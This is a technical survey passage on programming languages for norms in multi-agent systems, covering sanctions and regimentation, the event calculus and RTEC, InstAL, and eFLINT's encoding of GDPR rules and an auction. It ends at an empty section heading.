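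Delaying sanctions is closer to how human societies work. For example, a speed camera records an offence, and the fine arrives later. If the checks are delayed as well, a violation can go undetected, as when someone takes an item without paying in a shop without cameras and puts it back before anybody looks.

Under both delayed schedules, the interpreter could put off its work forever. Aştefănoaei and colleagues therefore add a fairness condition for each rule l:

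```
♦□ enabled(l) → □♦ taken(l)
```

The symbol ♦ means "eventually" and □ means "always". If a rule becomes applicable and stays applicable, the interpreter must keep applying it from time to time. This guarantees a fine eventually, but sets no deadline. It doesn't guarantee a fine for somebody who took an item and then put it back on the shelf, because the rule against taking it did not stay applicable.

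Gates leave less freedom in timing because a late test could not prevent anything, so all four schedules test every action for forbidden states before it takes effect. Aştefănoaei and colleagues reduce the computation this takes by putting regimentation rules in a separate part of the program and restricting them to brute facts. The interpreter can then test those rules alone and leave the others for later. In the original design, viol⊥ could depend on a chain of other violations, so the interpreter had to apply all the counts-as rules after every action.

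The acceptable delay between checks depends on how quickly agents can act. For cars on a motorway, Testerink suggests that checking the norms every 30 milliseconds would miss practically nothing, because a car cannot change lanes and move back in that time. If the only sensors are attached to road signs, the interpreter can wait about as long as the fastest car takes to drive from one sign to the next.

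### One norm, several interpreters

A single interpreter for a national road network would have to process reports from every sensor in the country. Testerink's language divides the work by giving each road segment its own interpreter and its own facts. Earlier systems also divided the environment, but they had difficulty with norms that applied across the divisions. In one of them, agents in a factory could work longer shifts in quiet rooms than in noisy ones, but the designers had no way to write a norm for an agent who moved between them halfway through a shift.

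Testerink's solution is to label facts with the place that holds them. The speed-limit norm for segment a reads:

```
norm {
  name: speed_limit.
  precondition: passed_sensor(Car,Sensor), speed_limit(Sensor,Limit),
                next(Sensor,Next,Segment).
  prohibition: $Segment:exceeds_limit(Car,Limit).
  deadline:    $Segment:passed_sensor(Car,Next).
  expiration:  $Segment:broken(sensors).
  violated:    $fineDB:+fine(Car,Sensor,100).
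  obeyed:      $fineDB:+obey_point(Car,Sensor).
}
```

In the example, car2 passes the last sensor in segment a at 108, where the sign shows a limit of 80. The norm gives drivers until the next sensor to slow down, and that sensor is in segment b. Segment a's interpreter creates the prohibition and queries segment b's interpreter about the car. If car2 is still above 80 at the next sensor, segment a sends a fine of 100 to a third interpreter, which manages the database of fines. If the car has slowed down, it earns a point for obedience, a kind of reward that the 2008 language did not have. If segment b's sensors are broken, the norm lapses and nothing happens to the driver.

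Repeat offences are still a problem, though a milder one. Each fine names the car and the sensor, so a car gets two fines for speeding at two places but only one for speeding twice at the same place. The points have the same limitation. Testerink suggests cancelling a fine for every 100 points, but a commuter who drives past the same ten sensors every day would never collect that many.

Communication is the bottleneck in the prototype. Whenever an action or a norm changes some facts, the interpreter sends the changes to every other interpreter, even those for which they are irrelevant.

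Testerink left regimentation out of the language. Undoing a forbidden action, as NPL's "fail" procedure does, requires an interpreter to log every change or copy all the facts. An action might also change facts in two interpreters, a and b, but lead to a forbidden state only in b. By the time b has undone its part, a may have processed a thousand other actions that relied on the change. Testerink suggests instead writing the prohibition into the action's precondition, so that the interpreter ignores the action from the start. This works only if the programmer knows in advance which actions lead to the forbidden state.

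### Institutions in which nobody can break a rule

ISLANDER is one of the early languages for electronic institutions. A designer uses its graphical interface to specify roles and the scenes in which agents interact, and a platform called AMELI runs the result. According to both Dastani and colleagues and Alechina and colleagues, agents can never violate the norms of such an institution, so the question of sanctions does not arise.

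This is feasible because the norms concern only messages, and the agents communicate through the platform. An institution of this kind does not need to record violations, impose fines or schedule them. It is harder to see how a platform could make an agent send an obligatory message, except by holding up everything else until the agent sends it. Dastani and colleagues set out to relax this restriction, and their language lets a programmer choose, for each norm, whether to prevent violations or punish them with fines.

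Sources disagree about S-MOISE+, the software that runs organisations written in MOISE+. Dastani and colleagues wrote in 2008 that agents could violate its norms but that it had no built-in response, while Alechina and colleagues, including Dastani, wrote in 2013 that it regiments them. Testerink's account partly supports both claims: S-MOISE+ imposes hard constraints, such as the maximum number of agents in a role, but agents can violate the softer ones that come from norms.

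### Blocking a command and controlling a room

Regimentation works perfectly in the 2008 language because the interpreter determines what every action does. If it rejects "embark", the passenger is not on the train, because being on the train is just an entry in the interpreter's records. On a real motorway, the car has already moved by the time a sensor reports it. Testerink points out that undoing the action in the records would not move the car back to the previous sensor. Dybalova and colleagues likewise see no realistic way to regiment a speed limit on a motorway, where speed bumps are not an option.

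In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) proposes placing a checking program between the agents and the building equipment they control. The program would use a model of the building to predict what each command would do and refuse those that break the rules. It can prevent forbidden commands from running, but it cannot guarantee the physical state that the rule is about.

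Suppose a norm requires a flat to stay above 18 degrees, and an agent asks to turn off the heating on a cold night. The checking program can refuse, and the heating stays on. The flat may still drop below 18 degrees if a tenant opens a window, the model underestimates how quickly the flat loses heat, or the boiler fails. None of these involves a forbidden command. Dastani and colleagues acknowledge that an environment can change without any action by an agent, but their transition rule covers only changes that agents cause.

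Ghoroghi draws two practical requirements from this. When the system refuses a command, it must leave the equipment under a fallback controller that engineers have certified as safe, because doing nothing can also lead to a violation. The system must keep monitoring the building after it allows a command, so that it can detect a breach the model did not predict. A norm about temperature therefore needs a way to detect and answer violations even when a gate is in place.

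Permitted commands can also interfere with one another. Each one may use part of a shared reserve, such as the spare capacity of a power line, and leave less for later requests. If the program judges requests one at a time, agents have a reason to claim capacity before they need it. Ghoroghi concludes that the system also needs a rule for sharing the reserve, but leaves the design of that rule open.

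## Norms defined over events and time

An interpreter can check whether a flat is warmer than 18 degrees from the current temperature alone, but many other norms depend on what happened earlier. On NetBill, the protocol for selling digital information, a merchant may send a consumer only a limited number of unrequested quotes, so the interpreter needs a count of those already sent. A consumer who accepts a quote must pay by a deadline that depends on when they accepted. In a vote, the chair may have to keep the ballot open for a minimum period.

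A system can store each obligation until it ends, as 2OPL does. With the event calculus, it instead derives the obligations and powers that hold now, or held at any past moment, from a set of rules and a time-stamped list of events.

### Properties that last until an event ends them

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986. It describes the world with fluents, which are properties whose values can change over time, such as whether two agents have a contract. Events start and end the periods in which a fluent has a certain value. Between those events the value persists, which logicians call the law of inertia, so programmers don't have to write a rule that a contract continues to exist from one minute to the next.

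Artikis and Sergot use the following predicates, in which F=V means that fluent F has the value V:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| happens(Act, T) | Action Act occurs at time T |
| initially(F=V) | F has the value V at time 0 |
| initiates(Act, F=V, T) | Act, at time T, starts a period in which F has the value V |
| terminates(Act, F=V, T) | Act, at time T, ends such a period |
| holdsAt(F=V, T) | F has the value V at time T |
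| holdsFor(F=V, I) | F has the value V during the intervals I |

The log of events supplies the "happens" facts, and the programmer writes the rules for "initiates" and "terminates". General rules, which are the same for every application, then determine what holds at a given time. This is the main one, with comments added:

```
holdsAt(F=V, T) ←
   happens(Act, T1), T1 < T,       // an earlier action
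   initiates(Act, F=V, T1),        // gave F the value V
   not broken(F=V, T1, T).         // and nothing has ended it since
```

Under a second general rule, a value counts as broken if some action terminates it at T1 or later, but before T.

Since T1 must be earlier than T, a fluent does not yet hold when the event that starts it occurs. If a merchant sends a quote at time 15, the consumer can accept it from time 16.

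The word "not" means that the interpreter has found no event that ended the property. Inertia therefore saves many rules, but if a rule for ending a property is missing, the property can persist when it shouldn't. In *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026), language models wrote event calculus rules, and one model left out the rule that clears everyone's vote when a new round begins. In that program, old votes persist and can affect later ballots.

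A fluent can also have no value, which is easy to overlook. An event that ends "suspended = true" does not establish "suspended = false". A rule that gives powers only to merchants for whom "suspended = false" holds will therefore still exclude a merchant whose suspension has ended, unless another rule sets the value to false.

### Power, permission and obligation as fluents

Artikis and colleagues divide the rules of an open system into four levels. The lowest covers what agents are physically capable of, and the next their institutional powers. Above these are permissions, prohibitions and obligations, and then sanctions. Artikis and Sergot's NetBill program represents capability, power, permission and obligation as fluents called can, pow, per and obl, so an agent can gain and lose them over time. This rule, with its role conditions abbreviated, gives a consumer C the power to accept merchant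 M's quote for goods GD at price P:

```
holdsAt(pow(C, accept_quote(C,M,GD,P)) = true, T) ←
   consumer(C, T),                         // C has the role of consumer
   merchant(M, T),                         // M has the role of merchant
   holdsAt(quote(M,C,GD,P) = Expiry, T),   // M has made this quote
   T ≤ Expiry.                             // the quote has not expired
```

The quote expires 10 time-points after the merchant sends it. The consumer then loses this power, or loses it earlier if either agent leaves its role. No event has to end the power, because the rule tests its conditions separately for each time.

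If a consumer with this power accepts, a contract begins, and the contract obliges the consumer to pay. Kouvaras and colleagues describe a rule for this that uses a slightly different notation:

```
initiatedAt(obl(send_EPO(Cons, iServer, GD)) = true, T) ←
   happensAt(start(contract(Merch, Cons, GD) = true), T).
```

When a contract between merchant Merch and consumer Cons starts, the consumer becomes obliged to send an electronic payment order (EPO) to iServer, a trusted server that handles the payment and delivery. The interpreter generates the "start" event itself whenever a fluent begins to hold. An acceptance made without the necessary power does not start a contract, so it creates no obligation.

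In Artikis and Sergot's version, the obligation ends when the consumer sends an order for at least the agreed price. The deadline is a separate event called "timeout". If the obligation still holds when the timeout occurs, the timeout ends it and triggers a sanction. Their sample run includes this sale:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | A merchant offers a consumer a book for 23 | The consumer has the power to accept from time 16 |
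| 22 | The consumer accepts but cannot afford the book | The contract is valid, but the consumer had no permission to accept |
| 25 | The consumer tries to give up its role | Nothing changes, because an agent with an outstanding payment has no power to leave |
| 28 | The consumer pays 13 | The obligation remains |
| 32 | The deadline passes | The consumer loses its role, along with the role's powers and permissions |

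The sanction at time 32 depends on what the consumer did at time 22. If the consumer had been able to afford the book but failed to pay, it would have been suspended for only 10 time-points. If it had accepted without permission but then paid, it would have faced no penalty. The program can distinguish these cases because it records the violation at time 22 as another fluent, which persists until the deadline.

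### Power without permission, and permission without power

Artikis and Sergot use unsolicited quotes to show that an agent can have either power or permission without the other. A merchant has permission to send a consumer a quote if the consumer asked for one, or if the merchant has sent that consumer fewer than 10 unsolicited quotes. They offer two alternative rules for power, a broad one that lets a merchant make a valid quote to any consumer and a narrow one that requires the consumer to have asked for it.

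| | Broad power rule, 10 unsolicited quotes already sent | Narrow power rule, 3 unsolicited quotes already sent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the merchant have power to send another? | Yes | No |
| Does it have permission? | No | Yes |
| Can the consumer accept the quote? | Yes, and this creates a contract | No |
| Does the merchant face a penalty? | Yes | No |

Under the broad rule, the eleventh quote is spam but also a real offer, so a consumer who likes the price can hold the merchant to it. Under the narrow rule, the fourth quote is only an advertisement. The merchant has done nothing wrong, but the consumer would have to request a quote before there was anything to accept.

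The choice of power rule also affects what sanctions are available. Artikis and Sergot's rules for fines apply only if the merchant has enough money, so a merchant without funds could send forbidden quotes without being fined. They therefore add a rule that suspends a merchant once it has sent 100 unsolicited quotes to one consumer. A suspended merchant has no power to make quotes, so it cannot create new contracts. It regains the power if the count falls, for example because the program stops counting old quotes.

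### Intervals over a stream of events

Searching back through the log for every question becomes slow when thousands of events arrive each minute. *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* (Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras, 2015) describes the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC), which calculates the intervals during which each fluent has a given value and stores them for later use.

For a fluent that events start and end, RTEC finds all the start and end points. It matches each start with the first end after it and ignores any further starts in between. If events start a suspension at times 3 and 6 and another event ends it at time 10, the result is a single interval from 3 to 10.

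Programmers can also define a fluent by combining the intervals of other fluents. RTEC does this with union, intersection and relative complement, which removes some intervals from others. Kouvaras and colleagues use relative complement in a protocol for debates, in which a proponent defends a claim against an opponent and a third agent declares the winner. The debaters take turns, and each turn has a time limit. Without a limit, the other agents might wait forever for a message and could never conclude that an agent had chosen not to speak.

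Conceding a point is "proper" while the agent has what the protocol calls an unconfirmed premise about it, which an agent can acquire when the other side claims the point. Conceding is "timely" during the agent's own turn. A concession that is proper but not timely is "objectionable":

```
holdsFor(objectionable(Protag, concede, Q) = true, I) ←
   holdsFor(proper(Protag, concede, Q) = true, I1),   // 5 to 20
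   holdsFor(timely = Protag, I2),                     // 5 to 12
   relative_complement_all(I1, [I2], I).              // 12 to 20
```

In the example in the comments, conceding point Q is proper for the opponent from time 5 to 20, but the opponent's turn lasts only from 5 to 12. RTEC removes the second interval from the first, so a concession is objectionable from 12 to 20. Each interval includes its start but not its end, so a concession at 11 is in time and one at 12 is late.

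An objectionable concession, such as one the opponent makes at 15, takes effect unless another agent objects. If the opponent concedes at 9, an objection makes no difference. A concession at 25 has no effect, with or without an objection, because the opponent no longer has an unconfirmed premise to concede.

### Rules that depend on one another

In the example, the interval from 5 to 20 holds only if the opponent has not successfully conceded in the meantime. A successful concession turns the unconfirmed premise into an explicit one, after which conceding is no longer proper. The rules are therefore circular. Whether a concession succeeds can depend on whether it is objectionable, which depends on whether it is proper, which depends on the agent's premises and therefore on earlier concessions.

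The circle causes no contradiction, because the premises at time 15 depend only on events before time 15. But the original RTEC could not handle such rules, because it calculated all of a fluent's intervals before moving on to the fluents that depended on it, and in a circle no fluent can be calculated first. This is a serious restriction for norms. NetBill has a circle too, since an agent can get a contract only if it is not suspended, and breaking a contract can lead to suspension.

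*Stream Reasoning with Cycles* (Mantenoglou, Pitsikalis and Artikis, 2022) extends RTEC to handle fluents that depend on each other in a circle. The extended version treats all the fluents in a circle as one unit when ordering its calculations. Within the unit, it calculates values at individual time-points and stores each result.

They illustrate the method with a committee vote. A motion's status goes from "null" to "proposed", "voting" and "voted", and then back to "null" when the chair declares the result. A proposal counts only if the status is "null". Suppose the chair declares a result at time 30, and agents propose the motion again at 40 and at 50. To assess the proposal at 40, RTEC has to check that the declaration was valid, which means checking that the ballot had closed properly, and so on back to the start of the records. It then stores the status at 40 as "null". For the proposal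 at 50, it starts from this stored status and finds that the proposal at 40 changed it to "proposed", so the second proposal has no effect. RTEC does not need to examine the earlier events again.

Suppose RTEC is processing ω time-points, a circle contains r combinations of fluents and values, and k is the cost of checking whether one of them starts or ends at a given time. The worst-case cost is then:

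```
with stored results:      O(ωk)
without stored results:   O(ω²rk)
```

When the period doubles, RTEC's worst-case running time doubles if it stores its results and quadruples if it doesn't. In tests on simulated voting and NetBill messages, a version without storage exceeded the 10-second limit for periods of 80 time-points, while the full version stayed below it.

Mantenoglou and colleagues also tested the system on a desktop computer with real position signals from ships. The system processed 16 hours of signals from around the French port of Brest, about 42,000 events, in just over 1.5 seconds. Sixteen hours of signals from all European seas, about 1.4 million events, took just under 3 minutes. The rules in these tests identified activities such as fishing and tugging rather than violations of norms, but they used the same kind of calculation. *Incremental Event Calculus for Run-Time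 Reasoning* (Tsilionis, Artikis and Paliouras, 2022) presents a different extension of RTEC, which works incrementally and outperforms the original in many practical cases.

### InstAL and the possible histories

RTEC calculates what follows from events that have occurred. Designers may also want to know what could happen under a set of norms, for example whether any sequence of events would let a late bid win a contract. They can use InstAL, a language from the University of Bath, for both tasks. It draws on the event calculus but separates events in the outside world from institutional events, which exist only because of the rules.

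Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016), in *InstAL*, demonstrate the language with a tendering process, in which a client publishes a request for tenders (RFT) and bidders respond. Two of their rules are:

```
publishRFT(Agent, RFT) generates intPublishRFT(Agent, RFT)
   if roleOf(Agent, requester);

intPublishRFT(Agent, RFT) initiates
   perm(registerBid(Agent1, Bid, RFT)),
   perm(intRegisterBid(Agent1, Bid, RFT)),
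   pow(intRegisterBid(Agent1, Bid, RFT))
   if roleOf(Agent1, bidder);
```

The first is a generation rule, InstAL's form of a counts-as rule. If an agent with the role of requester publishes a request, this counts as an official publication. The second is a consequence rule, which starts or ends fluents. Here the official publication gives every bidder permission and power to register a bid.

An event without permission produces a violation, and an institutional event without power has no effect. A bidder who tries to register a bid before publication has neither permission nor power, so the attempt is a violation and no bid is registered. In InstAL everything is forbidden unless the agent has permission, the opposite of the default in the 2010 version of NPL. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* also distinguishes permission from power in its rules, and implements the rules in answer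 set programming, as InstAL does.

In answer set programming, the programmer describes the conditions that a solution must meet, and a program called a solver finds the sets of facts that meet them. InstAL's translator turns the norms into such a description. Each solution, called an answer set, is one possible sequence of events with the resulting permissions, powers and obligations at every step. To check whether a bid could win without a review, a designer can add that outcome as a condition. If the solver finds no answer set, the outcome cannot happen within the number of steps that the designer chose. Designers could not run this check in García-Camino and colleagues' "machine language" for norms, because its interpreter works only forwards.

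The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of events. If any of 10 events can occur at each of 6 steps, there are a million possible sequences. Padget and colleagues therefore advise designers to restrict the search carefully. This problem doesn't arise when InstAL monitors a running system, because the solver receives one actual event at a time and returns a single next state.

Designers can also split a large process into smaller institutions and test each one separately. The tendering example has four, for publication, review, decision and notification. Extra rules link them so that, for example, the end of the submission period in the first institution starts the review in the second. InstAL has no built-in groups or roles. Alechina and colleagues found that it had the fewest organisational constructs of the systems they compared, which keeps the model concise but leaves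 designers to write these constructs themselves. They also mention a learning system that revises InstAL programs to produce the outcomes a designer wants.

InstAL does not impose sanctions. It records violations and obligations, and the participants have to respond to them.

### Clocks, late messages and missing payments

Conclusions in the event calculus depend on the times in the log. A NetBill quote from time 15 is valid up to and including time 25. If the consumer accepts when its own clock shows 25 but the merchant's shows 26, they will disagree about whether they have a contract. Artikis and Sergot suggest that a central server, trusted third parties, or each participant running its own copy of the program could calculate the state of the protocol. Separate copies will produce the same result only if they receive the same events with the same times, so the participants still need a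 common source for both.

Deadlines also need a clock. In the debate protocol, an external clock sends the events that end each turn. InstAL measures time only by the order of events, so the end of a submission period is an event that someone has to report. It also requires a single order for all the outside events in an institution. If a bid and the deadline arrive together, whoever orders them decides whether the bid is late. *Stream Reasoning with Deadlines* (2022) extends an event calculus framework to handle properties that expire at a set time if they haven't already ended, such as an agent's ability to second a motion.

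Messages can also arrive late. RTEC runs at regular intervals and considers only events from a recent period, called the window, so that the amount of computation does not grow with the whole history. Suppose it runs every 10 minutes with a window of 30 minutes. At minute 60, it considers events that occurred after minute 30. If a consumer pays at minute 45 but the message arrives at minute 52, RTEC misses the payment at minute 50 and takes it into account at minute 60. If the consumer pays at minute 25 and the message arrives at minute 55, RTEC never takes the payment into account.

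A longer window loses fewer events but takes longer to process. Mantenoglou and colleagues found that long windows were necessary for accurate results on ships, whose signals can arrive more than six hours late when satellites relay them. When RTEC monitors norms, it can correct its intervals after a late payment message arrives, but someone must still refund the consumer if the system has already issued a fine.

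If the message never arrives, the interpreter cannot tell whether it was lost or the consumer never paid. Inertia keeps the obligation in force until the timeout, and the program then sanctions the consumer even if they paid. Artikis and Sergot's program can detect one type of faulty log, which records an agent performing an action it was physically incapable of, such as sending a payment order without sufficient funds. It has no comparable test for missing events.

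### Too many pairs of agents

A system with 1,000 consumers and 1,000 merchants has a million possible pairs, and a rule about pairs may require the interpreter to consider each of them. Kouvaras and colleagues observed this effect by accident when, in some of their experiments, the language model added the merchant to the obligation in the payment rule. The program then had a separate fluent for each pair. RTEC calculated the same intervals for the obligations but took substantially longer to reason.

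Leaving out the merchant also has a drawback. If a consumer buys the same item from two merchants, the shorter rule creates only one obligation, which a single payment could discharge. Artikis and Sergot acknowledge a similar simplification in their program and recommend giving each transaction its own identifier. This keeps the two debts separate, but each new transaction adds fluents for the interpreter to track.

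## Norm programs written from legal texts: eFLINT

eFLINT is a language for writing norm programs from laws, regulations and contracts. Van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *eFLINT* (2020), and its developers have revised it several times since. NetBill's designers wrote their own rules, so they could choose ones that a computer can check, but a bank that holds customer data has to start from an existing law, with phrases such as "without undue delay".

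### Why the norms need their own program

The rules an application must follow can change when a legislature amends a law, a court interprets it differently, or the parties to a contract renegotiate it. If programmers have spread the rules through the application's code, they must find every affected line after each change, and they will struggle to show a customer which legal rule led to a decision. With eFLINT, developers write the norms in a separate program, which the application consults through a component called a reasoner. They can then update the norms, often without changing the application.

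Access control languages such as XACML already separate rules from software, but they have no concept of obligation or institutional power. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) argues that legal norms need more than a mechanism that blocks forbidden actions, because no system can prevent every violation by design. People disagree about what a norm means, norms can conflict, and some obligations require a person to do something that software cannot force.

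### Interpretation, qualification and assessment

Interpretation turns a legal text into a set of norms. Qualification describes real events in the terms of those norms. For example, a raised arm usually counts as a request to speak in a classroom, but as a bid at an auction. Assessment determines whether the qualified events comply with the norms. eFLINT automates assessment. Interpretation and qualification need legal judgement, and the parties may dispute them in court.

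Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, shows how this works. It gives people the right to have an organisation correct inaccurate data about them "without undue delay". Van Binsbergen and colleagues interpreted it in 2020 as a power to demand a correction, a duty to make it, and a power to end the duty once the data is accurate. Here are the first two, with comments added:

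```
Act demand-rectification
  Actor subject               // the person the data is about
  Recipient controller        // the organisation responsible for the data
  Related to purpose          // what the data is used for
  Creates rectification-duty()    // the effect of the demand
  Holds when (Exists data, processor:
    subject-of() && processes() && !accurate-for-purpose())

Duty rectification-duty
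  Holder controller           // has to make the correction
  Claimant subject            // is entitled to it
  Related to purpose
  Violated when undue-rectification-delay()
```

The empty brackets are shorthand that the interpreter fills in with the relevant person, organisation and purpose. The condition after "Holds when" is true if data about the person is being processed on the organisation's behalf and is inaccurate for the purpose of the processing.

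The program has a fact named "undue delay" but does not define it. The fact begins to hold when something outside the program reports an event. In the developers' experiments, a timer did this. Suppose one bank sets its timer to 10 days and another to 60. Both can run the same norm program, but on day 30 an uncorrected address is a violation only at the first bank. A customer who objects to the 60 days is disputing the qualification, which can be settled without rewriting the norm.

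eFLINT uses events to represent changes that the law does not describe. Events resemble actions but have no performer. For example, the GDPR has no concept of moving house, although a move can make a stored address inaccurate. When the bank learns of a move, it triggers the event "data-change", and the old address stops being accurate for its purpose.

### Every duty has a claimant

eFLINT's duties and powers come from the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld, who analysed legal positions as relations between two parties. If one party has a duty to do something, another party has a claim to have it done. If one party has a power, another is liable to its effects, meaning that the exercise of the power binds them. An NPL obligation names only the agent who must act, whereas an eFLINT duty names both the holder and the claimant.

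In the 2020 design, a component that runs an eFLINT program notifies a duty's holder and claimant when the duty arises and when the holder violates it. After a violation, the claimant may have a further power, such as reporting it to an authority that can impose a penalty.

### Bob buys a watch

The 2025 paper by van Binsbergen and colleagues introduces the rest of the language with an auction. These are the main parts of the program, with comments added:

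```
Act place-bid Actor bidder Related to object, price
  // who may bid:
  Holds when bidder
  // two preconditions:
  Conditioned by display(object),
    price > Max(Foreach bid: bid.price When bid.object == object)
  // the effect, a new numbered bid:
  Creates bid(int = Count(Foreach bid: bid When bid.object == object))

Physical raise-hand Syncs with place-bid(   // a raised hand counts as a bid
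    bidder = actor, object = object,
    price = min-price-of.price + increment *   // one increment per earlier bid
            Count(Foreach bid: bid When bid.object == object))
  // when the gesture has this meaning:
  When bidder(actor) && display(object) && (min-price-of.object == object)

Duty payment-duty
  Holder bidder                             // owes the money
  Claimant auctioneer                       // can claim it
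  Related to price
  Violated when undue-payment-delay()

Act end-bidding Holds when auctioneer(actor)
  // the winner now has to pay:
  Creates payment-duty(bidder = highest-bid.bidder,
                       price = highest-bid.price)
  // the display and the bids on the object end:
  Terminates display,
             bid When bid.object == display.object
```

Placing a bid is an institutional action. The "Conditioned by" clause lists its preconditions: the object must be on display, and the price must exceed every earlier bid on it. Raising a hand is a physical action, and "Syncs with" links the two so that raising a hand also places a bid. The link is one-way, so placing a bid by other means does not trigger the action of raising a hand.

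Bids, like fluents in the event calculus, persist until something terminates them. The highest bid instead comes from a derivation rule, so the interpreter recomputes it from the current bids.

In the sample run, Alice, Bob and Chloe are bidders and David is the auctioneer. The watch has a minimum price of 100, and the increment is 20.

| Step | Earlier bids on the watch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| David starts the bidding | 0 | The watch is on display |
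| Alice raises a hand | 0 | Alice bids 100 |
| Bob raises a hand | 1 | Bob bids 120 |
| Alice raises a hand | 2 | Alice bids 140 |
| Chloe raises a hand | 3 | Chloe bids 160 |
| Bob raises a hand | 4 | Bob bids 180 |
| David ends the bidding | 5 | Bob has a duty to pay David 180 |

The paper's prose gives the debt as 140, from an increment of 10, but the code sets the increment to 20.

The last line of "raise-hand" determines whose hands count. A spectator who waves to a friend places no bid, but a registered bidder who does the same raises the price by 20. Bob could even outbid himself by raising a hand twice in a row. A human auctioneer, judging on the spot, would probably ignore the bidder's wave and Bob's second raise, but here the programmer has decided in advance which gestures count as bids.

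The payment duty has a similar weakness because the fact "undue-payment-delay" is a single yes-or-no value for the whole program. Once it holds, every winner who still owes money is in violation, including one who won a minute ago. The GDPR program avoids this by recording each delay for a particular organisation, purpose and person.

A programmer can also declare a type of fact "open", so that the program does not assume unrecorded facts of that type are false. If the list of bidders is open and someone not on it raises a hand, the interpreter stops and queries the surrounding system to find out whether that person is a bidder.

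### A forbidden action still takes effect

If an agent performs an institutional action without permission, the eFLINT interpreter records a violation and carries out the action anyway. Early versions required the keyword "Force" for this. No keyword has been needed since version 3, because the developers wanted to keep permission separate from power. The priest who married a couple against instructions still created a valid marriage, so a program that deleted the marriage from its records would get the law wrong.

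A more practical reason comes from the GDPR program. Suppose a shop records a customer's address without consent, and the address is out of date. Under the current rule, the program records both a violation and the fact that the shop is processing the data. The customer's power to demand a correction depends on that fact. If the interpreter ignored the forbidden action, the customer would not have this power, and the shop would gain from breaking the law.

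In the auction, a forbidden action can have less obvious effects. Suppose Alice has bid 100 and Bob 120, and Chloe's software then triggers "place-bid" directly at 110. This is forbidden because a bid has to exceed all earlier ones. Bob remains the highest bidder, but the program now counts three bids, so the next raised hand counts as a bid of 160 instead of 140.

The rule also gives agents more power than a programmer might expect. If Chloe triggers "end-bidding", she commits a violation, because only the auctioneer may do that. But by default, the bidding still ends and the highest bidder still owes the money. To deny Chloe the power as well as the permission, the programmer must attach a condition to the action's effects, such as "When auctioneer(actor)". InstAL has the opposite default, since an institutional event without power has no effect.

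The conditions on a physical action, by contrast, limit what an agent is able to do. Performing the action is a violation only if it triggers a forbidden institutional action.

An application can still enforce norms by regimentation if it queries the reasoner before carrying out an action and blocks the action if it isn't permitted. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also used the 2020 version to tell agents about their duties in advance, and to respond afterwards to forbidden actions and broken duties.

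### FLINT, the version for lawyers

eFLINT stands for "executable FLINT". FLINT is a notation in which legal experts fill in tables, called frames, with fragments of the legal text. The frame for conducting a marriage, for example, lists who performs it, whom it concerns, what it creates (a valid marriage) and what it ends (an attempt to marry). Software can translate the frame into eFLINT code that runs, but the code may not behave as intended.

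In this example, the translated program treats "valid marriage" as a single yes-or-no fact, so it can represent many couples but only one marriage. A programmer can assume that there is only ever one couple, which is enough for judging a historical case, or redefine the fact to apply to each couple separately, which a marriage registry would need. Either change can go in a separate file that extends the original, so both applications can share the same interpretation of the law. Programmers can't decide between the two from the legal text, because the choice depends on the software.

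### Eleven systems, one in regular operation

The 2025 paper draws on eleven software systems that students, researchers and practitioners built using eFLINT. Its uses in these systems include judging individual cases, monitoring running systems, advising agents and generating access control policies. Most of the eleven are laboratory experiments or demonstrations with stakeholders in realistic test environments.

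The exception is an operational service for the Dutch Metropolitan Innovations ecosystem, a national data-sharing network. Its eFLINT programs cover the GDPR, the network's own rules and its members' data-sharing agreements. The service uses these programs to authorise data transactions, monitor transactions for later audits, and issue statements for certification.

The developers had also tried the language on a banking problem in 2020, with ABN AMRO and ING. The banks wanted to share customer data to improve their risk assessments while complying with the GDPR and keeping some data secret. Three programs, each under 100 lines, covered parts of the GDPR, a bank's internal policy and the sharing agreement. Each pair of bank and client had its own copy of the GDPR program, which worked like a contract between them.

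These projects are good evidence that developers can build eFLINT into very different systems, but weaker evidence that the encoded interpretations of the law are correct, because running a program shows only what follows from an interpretation.

### Two interpreters and a wrong answer

eFLINT has two main interpreters. The reference interpreter, written in Haskell, favours readable code over speed, and its developers consider it impractical beyond basic examples for users who build software on top of it. The newer one translates eFLINT into the language of Clingo, a solver for answer set programming, the technique behind InstAL. Van Binsbergen and colleagues compared the two on artificial tests:

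| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Long chains of derived facts | Clingo version 2 times as fast, rising to 25 times |
| Heavy arithmetic | Clingo version about 2 times as fast |
| Combining and comparing many facts | Clingo version 2 times as fast, rising to 17 times |
| Long scenarios with moderate work at each step | Clingo version faster, but its lead shrinks as the scenario grows |
| Listing prime numbers | Reference interpreter faster |

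The lead probably shrinks because the reference interpreter handles one step at a time and uses only the latest states. Clingo receives the whole scenario as a single set of rules and may not take advantage of the order of events.

The translation also exposed an error in the reference interpreter. *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes a program in which an administrator controls any data set that nobody else controls. When Amy takes control of the X-rays, the administrator should lose it, but the interpreter reports that both have control. Changing the name of the type "user" to "agent" reverses the answer.

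This happens because the reference interpreter can draw a conclusion from the absence of a fact, add that fact later, and never revisit the conclusion. Names matter because they influence the order in which it applies the rules. This is a serious fault in a language for legal texts, which often state a general rule followed by exceptions. On 108 test cases, the reference interpreter and the Clingo version disagreed only where a conclusion depended on something being absent. The Clingo version returns no answer when rules contradict each other and lists every outcome when they allow several, so the programmer can see that something is wrong.

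With Clingo, users can also search for scenarios instead of supplying them. In another part of the same example, anyone who accesses a data set must notify its controllers within ten time steps. Esterhuyse and colleagues searched for a scenario in which agents performed only permitted actions but still violated a duty. They found none at first because nothing in their model made time pass. Once they added a rule that each step takes one unit of time, the solver found counterexamples. In one, Dan accesses the X-rays and has not told Amy by time 11.

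However, the Clingo version does not support open facts or distinguish physical from institutional actions. It also needs the norms and the whole scenario at the start, whereas the reference interpreter accepts new events and norms as it runs.

### What still needs a programmer

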